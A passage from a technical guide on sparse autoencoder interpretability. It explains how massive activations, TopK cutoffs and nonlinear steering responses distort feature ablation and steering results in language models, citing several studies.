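Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of the overall size of the counterpart's activations to that of the original. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, the error is 0.195 if ρ is 0.95 but 0.48 if ρ is 0.8. Predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

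On a stored set, a high layer error shows that the features from the two training runs differ even on the strongest examples. A low error is weaker evidence that they match, because they may still differ on text that activates them weakly. The check also needs a second training run, which is often unavailable. Li's language-model study required training new autoencoders because no public release included one.

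### Large effects caused by broken cancellation

The features with the largest ablation effects can be the least likely to recur in another training run. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on ten language models and ranked the features by how much zeroing each one raised the prediction loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Two features match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

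The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates of h at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In the most affected models, they put 93% or more of the variation in h along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An autoencoder can reconstruct this component with one feature along PC1, or with several features that point partly along PC1 and whose remaining parts cancel.

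Suppose the component along PC1 has length 10. Two features have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), where the first number is the part along PC1 and the second is the part perpendicular to it. With activations of 8.33, they contribute (5, 6.67) and (5, −6.67), which add up to (10, 0). Removing the first feature leaves (5, −6.67). The edit therefore adds a perpendicular component that the original activation did not have, and any damage this does counts as the feature's effect. Keeping the error term does not help, because the edit still subtracts the same vector.

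Broken cancellation explains the size of these effects. The missing matches have a related but separate cause. The sideways parts could cancel along almost any direction, so each training run can end up with a different one.

Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, leaving PC1 intact. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss. For many of these features, the sideways part makes up most of the vector, which makes the result less decisive. A more direct measure of cancellation is the sum of the squared lengths of the features' sideways contributions, divided by the squared length of the contributions' sum. Random groups of features had ratios of 0.89 to 0.99, which means almost no cancellation. Groups aligned with PC1 had ratios from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

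Adding up the effects of ablating these features one at a time can also give a very different total from ablating them together. In GPT-2, the separate increases in loss for the top 50 features sum to 4.83 per predicted token, but removing 455 features together, including most of those 50, raised the loss by only 2.39. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the totals for the top 50 nearly agree, at 5.50 separately and 5.65 together, but this is a coincidence. Removing only the parts along PC1 accounts for 0.28 one feature at a time and 4.43 for all 50 at once.

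The problem does not affect every model:

| Model | Variation along PC1 | All features with a match | Top 50 with a match | Top 50 with a match after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
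| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

In the two Gemma models, the top features recur more often than other features do. Llama falls in between, because its massive activations occur mainly at the first token, and the features that reconstruct them fire almost only there.

The share of features with a match also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. In the example above, the two features need a total activation of 16.7 to build what one aligned feature builds with 10, so penalising the size of activations favours the aligned feature. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. ReLU autoencoders trained with the penalty reached at least 95% in every model tested.

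For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding every feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with PC1. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features that fire and leaves the autoencoder unchanged. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 falls from 0.097 to 0.013. Ranking by gradients instead of ablations does not solve the problem. With gradients, the match rate was 12.5% for GPT-2 and fell from 92% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B.

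An analyst can estimate PC1 from the vectors h on the stored passages, including the first tokens, and then apply the same cutoff. If the feature exceeds the cutoff, the cancellation ratio for the features active at each peak shows whether their sideways parts cancel. Another warning sign is that h is many times longer at the peak than at ordinary tokens.

These autoencoders were fairly small and were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Delisle and Tan also checked public autoencoders for hidden reconstruction error, but not for missing matches. The error was small where the developers had normalized the model's vectors, and removing tokens with extreme values greatly reduced it in Qwen's autoencoders. The ablation problem may therefore be milder in such public autoencoders, though this is inferred from the reconstruction results.

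### Later features that switch on and off

To explain an ablation effect, an analyst may look at which features change in the next layer's autoencoder. With a TopK autoencoder, many of these changes come from its cutoff. Suppose it keeps two features and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If the ablation lowers the middle score by 0.2, to 2.9, that feature's activation drops from 3.1 to zero and the third feature's rises from zero to 3.0.

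In Li's tests on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. For a ReLU autoencoder, whose features turn on and off without a jump in activation, the share was 5%.

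Attribution graphs map how features influence one another, using slopes like those in gradient estimates. The calculation usually treats the set of active features as fixed. Li's alternative adds the predicted change to every score and applies the cutoff again. For one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activation changes from 74% to 12% of the true change.

The improved graph was nevertheless worse at predicting the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection, 0.146 with the original one and 0.237 when predicting no change. The language model itself has no cutoff, so its vector changes less than the switching features suggest. A change in the error term cancels the excess, but the test had left that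 change out.

The cutoff also makes graphs look less consistent between training runs than they are. After translating one run's features into another's, Li recovered 85% of a graph's squared size with all of the other run's features, but only 47% with those that made the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of excluded features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

A list of later features that switch on or off after an ablation therefore summarizes its effect poorly. An analyst can instead run the stored passages with and without the ablation, compare the features' scores before the cutoff is applied, and record how the next layer's error term changes. To test whether a later feature transmits the effect, the analyst can restore its original activation during the ablated run and see whether the output recovers.

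### When stronger steering does not have a stronger effect

Predicting the result of steering from an ablation effect requires an assumption about how the effect grows. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this assumption in two Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They selected features that predicted wrong answers and filtered out many that mainly tracked the format of the question. They tested each feature on the test prompts where it was most active, up to ten per feature, which is much like how a stored set of top-activating examples is chosen.

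They raised the feature's activation by one, two and four standard deviations at every token of either the question or the answer options. They then measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the highest logit among the wrong answers' letters. For the selected features, the absolute change in the margin grew both from one to two standard deviations and from two to four in 51.8% of 8,256 feature–prompt pairs, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

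Three unrelated numbers would be in rising order one time in six, so these responses are far from random. But a linear response would pass every time, and nearly half of the pairs failed. The average change grew 1.6 times, from 0.164 to 0.268, while the steering strength quadrupled. The test also ignores signs, so a margin that changed by +0.1, then −0.3, then +0.5 would pass. The share of pairs whose effect grew steadily in one direction is therefore at most 51.8%.

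The direction of the effect was not stable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the prompt format or the order of the answers, although neither changes the meaning of the question. The interventions also rarely changed the model's answer. Of the initially wrong answers, 0.19% became correct with the selected features and 0.06% with random ones.

Large changes in the logits did not always improve the answers either. For comparison, the researchers adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements, and edited the features it selected at the last token of the prompt. These edits moved the margin by 1.76 on average, but changed the probability of the correct answer by only about half a percentage point. They did not correct detectably more answers than edits to random features did.

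Besides weakening a feature in a stored passage, as described earlier, an analyst can strengthen it and plot the signed change in M against the activation. These runs should use 32-bit arithmetic because bfloat16, a lower-precision format, represents logits between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, which is about the size of many changes in this audit. Repeating the test after changing the passage's layout or the order of a list shows whether the sign depends on such details. If the curve reverses direction or changes sign, no single effect per unit of activation can describe the feature in that passage, and predicting the effect of stronger steering requires measuring it at the intended strength.
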